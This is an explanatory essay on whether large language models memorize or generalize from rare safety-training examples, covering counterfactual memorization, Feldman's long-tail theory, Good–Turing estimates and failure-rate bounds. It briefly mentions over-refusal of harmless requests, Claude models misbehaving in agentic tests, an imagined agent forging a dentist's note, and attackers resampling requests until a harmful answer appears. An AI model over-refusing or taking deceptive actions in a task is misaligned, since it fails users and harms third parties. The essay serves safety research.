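# Whether large models generalize from rare safety training cases or merely memorize them

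## What does it mean to memorize a safety example or to generalize from it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks. Safety training is the part of this process meant to make the model avoid harmful actions and answers. It relies largely on examples, such as a harmful request paired with a refusal. Some kinds of harm appear in thousands of these examples, while others, including some of the gravest, appear in only a few or none.

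After training on such a rare case, a model may give the right answer only to that example, which is roughly what researchers mean by memorization. Or it may also behave correctly on cases not in the training data, which is generalization. Both terms have more exact meanings, and a model can both memorize a single example and generalize from it.

### How a model is made, and where safety examples enter

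Few developers publish their whole training process, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. In midtraining, it trains on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. It then trains on long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has had little practice as an assistant.

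Post-training turns it into one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with desired answers. In preference training, it trains on a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

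Most safety examples enter during post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained their own models on the Olmo 3 data. They used 2.15 million conversations for supervised fine-tuning, including 150,000 about safety, and 270,000 preference pairs, including 26,000 about safety. Supervised fine-tuning seems to produce most of the visible reduction in unsafe answers. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested saved copies of the smaller Olmo 3 model on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public test. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. The rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% after reinforcement learning. These are averages over many kinds of harm, so they could hide a complete failure on a rare one.

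Developers can also add safety-related text before fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues mixed machine-written stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems into pretraining, at about 1% of the tokens. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added documents about a model's intended behaviour between pretraining and fine-tuning. Commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes pretraining followed by post-training towards the values in a written constitution. It also describes paid workers who choose between answers and test for safety, but it gives no counts for the training data.

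Safety training begins after the model has already trained on trillions of tokens, some of which probably discuss the rare harm that a safety example covers. A correct answer about that harm may therefore depend little on the safety example.

### Why some harms are rare in the data

One cause is that safety datasets reflect the requests their makers happened to collect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) sorted the prompts in a safety dataset and three public safety tests by kind of harm. The kinds that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together accounted for 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. Malware and cyberattacks, for example, made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. After ordinary preference training, three models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test prompts about kinds of harm that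 were rare in the training data, compared with 16.5% for kinds that were common in it.

One would expect that gap if coverage matters. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because some harms may be harder to recognize than others, and the comparison does not vary the share of one harm while holding the rest fixed. The rare categories also had a fair number of examples, since 2.1% of a dataset of roughly 11,000 is well over a hundred.

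Other harms are rare in safety data because models seldom commit them. This affects agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, because developers often build their safety data from recordings of what agents did. *StepSafe* (2026) describes an attempt to fill such gaps by deliberately provoking failures. This added 512 unsafe recordings and multiplied the share of reporting faults by 7.9, but environmental harm remained essentially uncovered. Developers can also rebalance the examples they have, though this doesn't help with a harm that has no examples. *DT-Guard* (2026), which concerns a model that screens for unsafe content, describes sampling across nine types of risk so that common harms do not displace sparse ones.

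Safety data can cover a harm poorly in three ways. It may contain few examples of the harm, at the extreme a singleton, which is the only example from its subpopulation (its group of similar cases). It may be narrow, with many examples that are all alike, as when every example is a short English question in a chat window. Or it may not include the harm at all. Tice and colleagues point out that the Olmo 3 safety examples mostly concern misuse by people, such as toxic content, while their own tests concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI system itself. A dataset could have a hundred thousand examples of misuse but none of a model deceiving its developer. An experiment on absent harms can show how far training on other harms generalizes, but not what a few examples of the absent harm would have taught the model.

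### Two definitions of memorization

Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, found no universally accepted definition of memorization. Under the most common one, verbatim memorization, a model has memorized a training text if some prompt makes it reproduce that text word for word. The usual test is to give the model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it produces the next 50. A near-copy, with a changed spelling or comma, counts as approximate memorization.

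This test works for leaked phone numbers but is a poor guide to safety training, because a model can also reproduce a text that is merely common. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". In the largest models they examined, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test would label memorized looked like common text of this sort. Stock refusals are also very common text. When Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained a model to give one fixed refusal, the model memorized the wording and generalized its use at the same time, soon giving the sentence almost word for word to harmful prompts both inside and outside its training data.

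Counterfactual memorization gets closer to the question. It measures how much better a model does on an example because that example was in its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example *x* as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

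Here *S* is a random part of the training data, *A(S)* is the model trained on *S*, and *M* measures how well that model does on *x*. The first term is the expected score when *S* includes *x*, and the second is the expected score when it does not.

Suppose the safety data contain only one example about forged notes. In it, a pupil writes, "Write a note from my dentist so I can skip gym on Tuesday," and the desired answer declines to forge the note and offers to help with an honest one. Someone trains ten models on random parts of the data and scores each by *M*, the share of its answers that decline. The five models whose data include the example score 0.95, 0.90, 1.00, 0.90 and 0.95, averaging 0.94. The five without it score 0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.30, averaging 0.28. Counterfactual memorization is the difference, 0.94 − 0.28 = 0.66, so the good behaviour depends heavily on that one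 example.

A low score is harder to interpret. If the models without the example had averaged 0.90, the difference would be only 0.04, because pretraining or neighbouring examples had already taught the behaviour. Averages of 0.10 and 0.08 also give a score near zero, but in that case the example taught almost nothing. Reporting both averages along with the difference helps distinguish the two cases.

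Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found both cases in real text. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and used next-token prediction accuracy as *M*. An announcement written in capitals scored 0.65, and a news story about a suspended pupil scored 0.28. A stock-options notice scored only 0.04 because the collection held many near-identical notices, so models that hadn't trained on this one could learn the same text from the others. The hardest documents also scored low, because even the models that trained on them could not predict them.

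### A ladder of tests for one rare harm

The same subtraction works when the test prompt differs from the training example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues call the result influence, which is how much including *x* in training changes the score on another text *x′*. Counterfactual memorization is the influence of an example on itself. If *x′* was not in the training data and training on *x* improves the model's behaviour on *x′*, the model has generalized from *x*.

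So one can start from the forged note and choose test prompts further and further away. The numbers in this table are imaginary.

| Test | Forged-note version | Declines, with the example | Declines, without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | "Write a note from my dentist so I can skip gym on Tuesday." | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Rewording | "I need something that looks like a dental appointment letter, to get out of PE." | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
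| Another request of the same kind | A letter in the bus company's name to excuse a late arrival | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Different kind of harm | Help with guessing a sister's password to read her diary | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Different setting | An agent with access to the pupil's email, told to "free up Tuesday", could write to the school as the dentist | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

When a model passes a test on the same prompt it was trained on, this shows little more than that it learned the example. If it fails, it never learned the example, so it has nothing yet to generalize.

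The rewording changes the wording of the request but not its meaning. If a model passes on the original and fails on the rewording, that is about the strongest evidence of pure memorization a behavioural test can give. Passing on both is only modest evidence of generalization, because the model may still be reacting to "dental" and "get out of".

The request for the bus company's letter has few of the surface clues, but it still asks for a forged excuse. This is probably the most important test for a rare harm, because users will bring new instances of the harm far more often than new phrasings of one old request. In the table, the example has helped, but the model still forges the letter in four out of ten answers.

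A model can learn to handle forged notes well without learning anything about diaries, so failing the password request is not a sign of memorization. Passing would suggest that the model had learned something broader, perhaps a reluctance to help one person deceive or intrude on another, but only if the example made the difference. It did not here, since models trained without the example decline nearly as often.

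No one asks the agent to forge a note, so it has to notice that one way to finish its task is forgery, and then not take it. Anthropic described a real failure of this type on its Alignment Science blog. Its Claude models had misbehaved in tests that cast them as agents, and the company came to think this was largely because of gaps in safety training. When it trained Claude 4, the vast majority of the relevant data was ordinary chat without tool use. This suggests that the problem was narrow data that left out the agent setting, not too few examples.

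The order is only a rough guide to difficulty. A model may handle a new kind of harm that it knows well from pretraining and still fail on an odd rewording of a familiar one. Each test also needs a similar but harmless request, such as "Write to my teacher asking if I can sit out gym, my knee hurts." A model that declines this as well may have learned only to avoid notes about gym. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and a model that does this could appear to succeed if the test included only harmful requests.

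### When both happen, and what a developer would do

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found cases in which training on a text that the model memorized also improved its accuracy on a related text. A report of an ice hockey match had a memorization score of 0.14, and including it in training raised accuracy on another website's differently worded report of the same match by 0.07. The most heavily memorized texts, those scoring above 0.4, had much less influence, possibly because many were junk that contained nothing useful for predicting other texts. The models were small, and the pairs with strong influence usually shared much of their wording, so the result shows only that memorization and generalization can occur together. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also reports, from other work, that memorizing rare examples can improve performance on similar rare groups,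 which is the core of the long-tail theory.

Researchers are unlikely to run the full comparison on a commercial model because it requires retraining the model for each example. Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model once for each of 50 sequences. With large models, a researcher can instead test the model before and after safety training, or remove a whole kind of harm from the data and test the model on it. The second method measures how the model handles harms that are absent from the data.

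If a model behaves well only on rewordings of its training examples, the developer has to write examples for each case, and harms that nobody foresaw need protection from outside the model. Anthropic, for instance, runs Fable 5 behind separate classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. If the good behaviour extends to other requests of the same kind, a few varied examples per harm may be enough, and the work shifts to listing the kinds of request. If the model would have behaved well without an example, the effort of writing more like it is better spent elsewhere. If a memorized example also helps the model answer similar requests, deleting it makes those answers worse too.

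When a model generalizes widely, the developer doesn't have to list every harm, but the model may have learned a different rule from the one the developer intended. Li and colleagues showed that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. Unlike a wrong memorized answer, which does damage on one prompt, a wrong rule that generalizes does damage in situations the developer may not have tested.

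## Why does theory say that rare examples have to be memorized?

Deep neural networks typically fit 95% to 100% of their training data, including wrong labels, and still do well on new cases. This conflicts with the traditional view that a learner shouldn't memorize odd examples, because fitting them makes it more complicated without making it better at new cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed an explanation called the long-tail theory. It says that when many rare kinds of case together make up a large share of the data, a learner that doesn't memorize lone examples loses accuracy on new cases.

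Feldman proved that, in an idealized classification problem, a learner has to memorize rare examples to reach the best possible accuracy. A learner can always memorize less, and the theorem gives the minimum accuracy it would lose by doing so.

### Feldman's setting

For example, a program might sort requests into two classes, "help" and "decline". The requests come from *N* subpopulations, such as requests for forged school notes or questions about medicine doses. In the simplest version, all requests in a subpopulation have the same correct label, so we can treat each subpopulation as a single point.

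Feldman starts with a list *π* of *N* possible frequencies. For each subpopulation, he picks a frequency at random from the list, then rescales the picked frequencies to add up to 1, which gives a distribution *D* over requests. The learner may know the list, but not which subpopulation got which frequency. A long-tailed list has a few large frequencies and very many small ones. In the standard example, the Zipf distribution, the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on.

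In Feldman's model, the correct labels come from a function *f* drawn at random from a distribution *F*. This distribution represents whatever could be known about the labels beforehand, including any tendency of similar subpopulations to share a label. The training set *S* contains *n* examples drawn independently from *D* and labeled by *f*. The learner *A* turns *S* into a classifier, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from *D*. The expected error is the average of this error over all the random choices, and opt is the lowest expected error any learner could achieve.

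### The price of a missed singleton

In a training set of this kind, some subpopulations appear many times, some once and some never. For those that appear once, the singletons, the theorem gives

$$\overline{\mathrm{err}}(\pi, F, A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt}(\pi, F) \;+\; \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{errn}_S(A, 1)]$$

The left side is the learner's expected error. The term errn(*A*, 1) is the number of singletons in *S* that the trained classifier still gets wrong, and *τ*₁ is the cost of each one:

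$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here *α* is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. A subpopulation with frequency *α* appears exactly once in *n* draws with probability *nα*(1−*α*)ⁿ⁻¹. So *τ*₁ is the average of *α* weighted by this probability, which is the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that it appeared exactly once.

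The proof starts from a classifier's error, which is the sum, over all subpopulations, of the subpopulation's frequency times the chance that the classifier gets it wrong. Frequencies and labels are independent in this setting, so a subpopulation's expected frequency given the training set depends only on how many times it appeared there. Every subpopulation that appeared once has the same expected frequency, *τ*₁, and getting it wrong adds *τ*₁ to the expected error. No learner can do better than an informed guess on subpopulations that never appeared, so those errors are already part of opt. The full theorem adds similar terms for subpopulations that appeared twice, three times and so on.

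Suppose the training set has 10,000 requests, with 600 subpopulations that appear once and 150 that appear twice. These counts are enough to estimate *τ*₁, because the expected number of subpopulations seen twice depends on the average of *α*² in nearly the same way as the top of the fraction:

$$\tau_1 \approx \frac{2 \times 150}{600 \times 10{,}000} = \frac{0.5}{10{,}000}$$

Statisticians know this as the Good–Turing estimate. It puts a subpopulation with one example in 10,000 at 0.5/10,000 of all requests, half its share of the examples, because many of the subpopulations that appeared once are rarer than 1 in 10,000 and turned up by luck. If the classifier gets all 600 singletons wrong, it loses 600 × 0.5/10,000 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points of accuracy. If it guesses and gets half of them right, it loses 1.5 points.

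Feldman's own figures are similar in size. With a Zipf distribution over 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and missing one adds about 0.47/*n* to the error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit the singletons has an error about 7 points above the optimum of about 15%.

How much accuracy a model loses by not memorizing rare examples depends on how much of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. If every subpopulation were either common or far rarer than that, the training set could still contain many singletons, which are the only examples from their subpopulations, but failing to memorize them would have almost no effect on accuracy.

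### From fitting to memorizing

A classifier fits an example if it labels it correctly after training. It has memorized the label if it would probably have got the example wrong without training on it, which is counterfactual memorization applied to labels. Fitting a singleton therefore requires memorization only when the learner can't work out its label from the rest of the data.

Real requests also seldom recur word for word, so getting one training request right is almost no use unless the classifier also gets other requests in its subpopulation right. Feldman therefore adds a condition called coupling, under which a classifier's predictions on a training example must resemble its predictions on the rest of that example's subpopulation. The strength of the coupling is a number *λ*₁ between 0 and 1, and the error added by a missed singleton becomes *λ*₁*τ*₁. A nearest-neighbour classifier,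 which copies the label of the most similar training example, has full coupling if the subpopulations lie far enough apart. Feldman also proves strong coupling for some linear classifiers and argues, without proof, that deep networks are likely to have it.

Coupling makes the theorem relevant to generalization. Without it, a learner could memorize the label of one forged note and still treat every other forged note as before, so memorizing that label wouldn't help it classify the others.

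### Why not memorize only the useful examples?

A learner ends up memorizing many singletons that are of little use, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them from the ones worth fitting. Feldman gives an example in which half the data comes from subpopulations with frequency 1/*n* and half from subpopulations with frequency 1/*n*². With 10,000 training examples, there are 5,000 subpopulations that each make up one request in 10,000, and 50 million that each make up one in 100 million. The training set then contains roughly 1,800 singletons from the first group and 5,000 from the second. The 1,800 matter because their subpopulations account for about 18% of future requests. The other 5,000 are nearly worthless, but each singleton from either group appears as one unfamiliar example, so the learner can't skip the 5,000 without also skipping the 1,800.

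Wrong labels raise the same difficulty. If a training set has fifty forged notes and one is labelled "help", the other forty-nine show that the label is wrong, and memorizing it would reduce accuracy. If the mislabelled note is the only forged note, the learner has no evidence of the mistake, and the given label is still the best guess as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. Feldman shows that the extra error from not fitting such an example is proportional to the margin, which is the probability that the given label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If one label in ten is wrong and there are two classes, the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the 3 points in the worked example become 2.4. The most accurate learner will therefore memorize some wrong labels and misclassify other examples from the same subpopulations.

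Some earlier experiments seem to contradict this. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) used regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely. With the right settings, their networks got worse at fitting noise but generalized just as well on real data, which suggests that a network can do without memorization. Feldman replies that nearly all of the regularized networks still fit the real training data almost perfectly, while their accuracy on test data was at most 78%. A gap that large means they had memorized many labels. Only two of the methods kept the networks from fitting the real data fully, and with those two, networks that fit less noise also did worse on the test data. I think Feldman is right that these networks were still memorizing, but results from two methods are weak evidence that networks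 need to memorize to generalize well.

Differentially private training, which limits memorization by restricting how much any one example can change the trained model, gives some indirect evidence for the theory. Feldman cites a comparison on photographs of house numbers in which a network reached 92.8% accuracy with ordinary training and 82.7% with private training. Better private methods may close part of this gap, so lost memorization may not explain all of it. The theory also predicts that limiting memorization hurts accuracy more for some groups than others. Feldman calculates the effect of capping a learner's memorization scores at 0.5 for two groups with 5,000 subpopulations each. The group with 50,000 training examples loses about 1.5 points of accuracy, and the group with 10,000 loses about 3.5.

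### Tests on images

Nobody can check the theorem directly on real data, because the true subpopulations and their frequencies are unknown. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested its consequences on three image collections: ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Retraining a network without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of the other collections, each on a random 70% of the training images. For each image, they then compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

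ImageNet training images with memorization scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3, and removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorized images therefore contributed slightly more to accuracy than random ones, but a comparison of such large groups can't show that any single image mattered.

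In the more telling test, Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image of the same class, where training on the first raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 percentage points. They found 35 pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. MNIST has many examples per class and little variety, so the theory predicts few pairs there.

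They then removed the paired training images from CIFAR-100, at most 2% of the training set, and trained new networks. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 paired test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss, as expected if each memorized image helped only with its own small subpopulation. However, some of the effect comes from how people assembled the collections. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs were similar-looking images from different sources.

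### Tests on language

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated part of this work on three tasks: classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. They trained the upper layers of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on 7,000 to 10,000 examples per task.

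The memorized examples were again atypical. Positive phrases made up 23% of the phrases in an average negative review sentence, but 36% in the most memorized tenth. One of these sentences praised a film's "tremendous promise" before criticizing its clichés. In the second task, one highly memorized example depended on inferring that a man at a keyboard is playing the piano, and the words "keyboard" and "piano" appeared together only twice in the training data. Removing the most memorized 30% of the review sentences lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 points for a random 30%. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

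This is weaker evidence than the image study. Zheng and Jiang computed their scores with influence functions instead of retraining the model. Influence functions estimate from the trained model how a prediction would change if one example counted slightly less. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of memorization research, prefer retraining because influence functions rest on assumptions that deep networks violate and often agree poorly with the results of removing an example. Zheng and Jiang checked that their scores gave the expected pattern on images, but they did not look for pairs of training and test examples. Their results therefore describe unusual examples as a group and can't show what a singleton contributes.

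Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, turned the misleading film review into a mathematical model. Suppose we score each review by its number of positive phrases minus its number of negative ones. Positive reviews cluster around a point *μ*. A share *p* of the negative reviews is typical and clusters around −*μ*. The remaining minority, a share 1 − *p*, is full of praise and clusters around 3*μ*, beyond the positive reviews.

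A linear classifier that fits one cluster to each class puts a single boundary between the two, so it misclassifies nearly all the atypical negative reviews as positive. Half of all reviews are negative, so its error is at least about (1 − *p*)/2, or 5% when *p* = 0.9, however far apart the clusters are. A classifier that fits a separate cluster to the atypical reviews can get close to zero error when the clusters are far apart. Adding dimensions doesn't help the linear classifier, because the three centres still lie on one line.

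Bolatov and colleagues give the better classifier a large advantage by telling it beforehand that the rare cluster exists and how large it is. Their main simulations used 7,000 examples, about 350 of them atypical. The analysis therefore shows that a learner needs enough capacity to represent a small subpopulation, which is a weaker claim than Feldman's that it must memorize singletons. In a separate simulation, they let the classifier fit 30 clusters to each class, far more than it needed, and it still found a boundary close to the best one.

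They also compared a version of DistilBERT with all its layers trained against one with only the last layer trained. The full version always made fewer errors on film reviews, and its lead shrank slightly as they removed the most memorized examples. That fits the theory, but training all the layers improves many things besides the ability to memorize.

### Combining memorized features

In Feldman's theorem, memorizing an example helps only with other examples from the same subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) finds that it can also help with combinations that never appeared in training.

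Zhou and colleagues' theory works like learning prices from shopping receipts that show only the total. Bread and milk appear on many receipts, so their prices are easy to learn. Saffron appears on only one, which totals £12, but if the other items on it cost £5, the saffron must have cost £7. The learner may work out from another receipt that a truffle cost £9. It can then predict £16 for saffron and a truffle together, even though no receipt lists both. In the theory itself, each example contains a few features out of a very large number, and the right answer is a weighted sum of them. Zhou and colleagues prove that a linear learner that fits the training data can recover the weights of most features in that data, including many that appear only once.

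The proof requires rare features to be so infrequent that most examples contain at most one. If saffron and truffle had appeared only on the same receipt, the learner could not have worked out their individual prices. A weight learned from one example also includes that example's noise, and these errors add up when a test case combines several rare features. A linear learner also combines features automatically, because it always adds up their contributions.

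Whether a neural network can combine what it has memorized depends on its architecture. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to add up the values of three images. Most images were digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters, each with an assigned value, that appeared in only one training example each. Every test example contained two of these characters. Three networks that processed each image separately before combining the results had test losses (a measure of error) between 0.14 and 0.18. Strong regularization, which kept them from fitting the training data as closely, raised their losses to between 0.64 and 2.87. A fourth network, which mixed the three images together from its first layer, fitted the training data almost perfectly but had a test loss of about 23.

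The test reused the same ten character images in new combinations, so it does not show that a network can recognize a new drawing of a character it has seen once. Regularization also affects more than how much a network memorizes. Zhou and colleagues tested only small networks on supervised tasks, and they note that memorization can hurt a network's ability to combine features when a rare feature has a wrong label or happens to occur alongside an unrelated one.

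### How far the assumptions hold

A learner has to memorize most when subpopulations share nothing, so that examples from one don't help predict labels in another. Feldman's bound also holds when *F* includes patterns that run across subpopulations, but these patterns reduce how much a learner has to memorize. In the worked example, suppose the other 9,400 requests were enough to predict 80% of the 600 singleton labels. A learner that memorized none of the singletons would then lose 0.6 points instead of 3. Language has many such patterns. A forged dentist's note has a lot in common with a forged reference or a forged receipt, and a learner that has seen those may not need to memorize the note.

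Feldman's theorem also concerns labels, while a language model produces text. It applies better to the choice between helping and declining than to the wording of an answer, where many versions may be equally good. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) studies a task closer to producing text, a simplified form of predicting the next symbol. Brown, Bun and colleagues prove there that any learner with nearly the best possible accuracy must store almost all the information in a large subset of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

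A related task in the same work shows why. Each subpopulation is a group of bit strings that share the same values at some positions and have random values at the rest. A learner given many strings from one group can identify the positions that vary and ignore them. With only one string, it cannot tell the fixed bits from the random ones, so it has to keep nearly all of them. Brown and colleagues also trained classifiers on artificial data of this kind and reconstructed singletons by querying the classifiers.

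Their proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which they call "a significant simplification" for language. They expect weaker versions to hold without that assumption, as long as a learner can't separate useful details from irrelevant ones. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that the analysis relies on extreme data in which singletons are central. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports that, in language models, existing methods for removing memorized text also damage general ability, because ordinary training uses the same parts of the network for both. However, the paper studies text repeated many times in pretraining, and it proposes a way to keep the two apart during training. The overlap may therefore result from how developers train models, and it does not show that singletons must be memorized.

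Pretraining probably weakens the argument most. Feldman's learner has only *F* and the training set, whereas a language model may have learned enough in pretraining to predict the label of a rare example, and can then fit it without memorizing it. In an extreme case, Feldman and Zhang took a network already trained on all of CIFAR-100, kept everything but its last layer, and trained new last layers on random parts of the same data. Only 38 images then had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The network had already learned the labels in the earlier training, so the later stage had almost nothing left to memorize. Pretraining on general text should have a smaller effect, because it rarely includes the exact examples that come later.

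The language studies suggest that models need some memorization even after pretraining, since DistilBERT was pretrained yet lost more accuracy without its most memorized examples. But DistilBERT has only 66 million parameters, and neither Zheng and Jiang nor Bolatov and colleagues compared models with different amounts of pretraining. Their results therefore don't show how much a model trained on trillions of tokens would still need to memorize.

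## What follows for safety data in which some harms appear once or never?

Suppose the 10,000 requests in the worked example are a safety dataset, in which 600 kinds of request appear only once. The long-tail theorem shows how much a model's overall error increases if it gets those 600 wrong. A developer also has to worry about kinds of request that don't appear at all, which probably make up a larger share of what users will send than those 600 do.

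### How much is missing from the data

The Good–Turing estimate also gives the share of future cases that will come from subpopulations missing from the data. A subpopulation with frequency *α* is absent from *n* draws with probability (1−*α*)ⁿ. When the frequencies are small, multiplying each one by this probability and adding up the results gives

$$\text{unseen share} = \sum \alpha(1-\alpha)^n \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1} = \frac{\text{expected number of singletons}}{n}$$

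If 600 of a dataset's 10,000 examples are the only ones of their kind, about 6% of future requests will be of kinds the dataset doesn't contain, and only about 3% will be of kinds that appeared once. Memorizing those 600 examples doesn't help with the unseen kinds, where the model has to rely on what it learned from other requests or in pretraining.

Collecting more data helps, but slowly. Feldman's figures for 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies imply that after 10,000 examples, about 12.6% of new cases would come from subpopulations not yet seen, falling to 2% after 50,000.

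The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If a developer counts every wording separately, nearly all 10,000 requests are singletons and nearly every future request is new. Feldman notes that subpopulations depend on how the learner represents the data, so they need not match categories that people would name. A count of singletons based on a list of harm categories may therefore have little to do with which requests are unfamiliar to the model.

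It also assumes that future requests are independent draws from the same distribution as the data. Safety datasets rarely meet this condition, because developers write many of the prompts themselves or pay people to attack the model. In the dataset that Kumar and colleagues examined, the rarer kinds of harm made up a much smaller share of the training prompts than of the prompts in public tests. The 6% would then apply to another dataset collected in the same way, which may differ considerably from real use. Attackers violate the assumption altogether, because they choose requests based on what works. If someone publishes a harmful request that a model answers, that kind of request can go from one in a million to common within a day.

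### When a rare harm can borrow from common ones

Different harms often call for related answers, so a model may handle a rare harm well because of what it learned from common ones. The theorem allows for this but doesn't show how much real harms have in common. If the model worked out the right answer for 80% of the unseen kinds, weighted by frequency, and failed on the rest, it would get 1.2% of all future requests wrong. If it instead guessed between "help" and "decline" for every unseen kind, it would get 3% wrong.

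Some evidence suggests that training on common harms could also affect how models handle rare ones. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models produce harmful answers through a mechanism shared across types of harm. But the model still has to recognize the rare request as harmful, and models handle some harms much better than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants on six types of harm using audio. Gemini-3-flash's rate of unsafe answers was 28.2 percentage points below its own average for physical harm and 17.2 points above it for psychological harm. Google doesn't publish Gemini's safety data, so rarity in that data is only one possible explanation for the difference.

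Borrowing can also give the wrong answer. A request for a forged dentist's note looks a lot like thousands of requests for ordinary letters, and a model that borrows from those will help with the forgery. A model may also wrongly refuse to write a ransom note for a theatre group to use as a prop, because the request looks like extortion. In such cases, the rare example may be the only evidence in the data for the right answer, so the argument for memorizing it applies in full. A developer with limited time should therefore look for singletons that a model trained on the rest of the data would get wrong.

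### Why average accuracy is the wrong target

The theorem weights each mistake by how often it occurs, but the harm from a mistake also depends on its severity. In the example, getting one singleton wrong adds 0.5/10,000 to the error. If that mistake does 1,000 times as much damage as an ordinary one, it does as much harm as getting 5% of ordinary requests wrong. Severity also changes which singletons are worth fitting. A kind of request that occurs once in 100 million requests has almost no effect on accuracy, but a service that answers a billion requests a day would receive about ten of them. If the harm is grave, a developer has good reason to write many more examples of it than its frequency would justify.

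Malicious users make average accuracy even less informative, because someone who finds one kind of harmful request that the model handles badly can send only that kind. They can also send the same request many times. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in 1,000 tries, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Wrong labels also matter more in the tail. If annotators mislabel 5% of the examples, about 30 of the 600 singletons will have wrong labels. No other examples correct those labels, so a learner that fits rare examples will fit the wrong ones too. If it applies each wrong label to the rest of its subpopulation, it will mishandle about 0.15% of future requests. That share is small, but it could include a grave harm that an annotator marked "help" by accident.

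Usynin and colleagues point out that mislabelled singletons look the same as useful ones during training. Training several models may help to tell them apart, because *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* reports that separately trained models tend to disagree less about valid rare examples than about outliers. People can also read the singletons, and checking 600 examples is far less work than checking 10,000.

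### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose a developer sends a model 300 independent harmful requests and it handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1−*p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

A model that passes 300 tests without a failure could still fail on one request in a hundred. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. A safety test may include only ten prompts for a rare harm, and passing all ten is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

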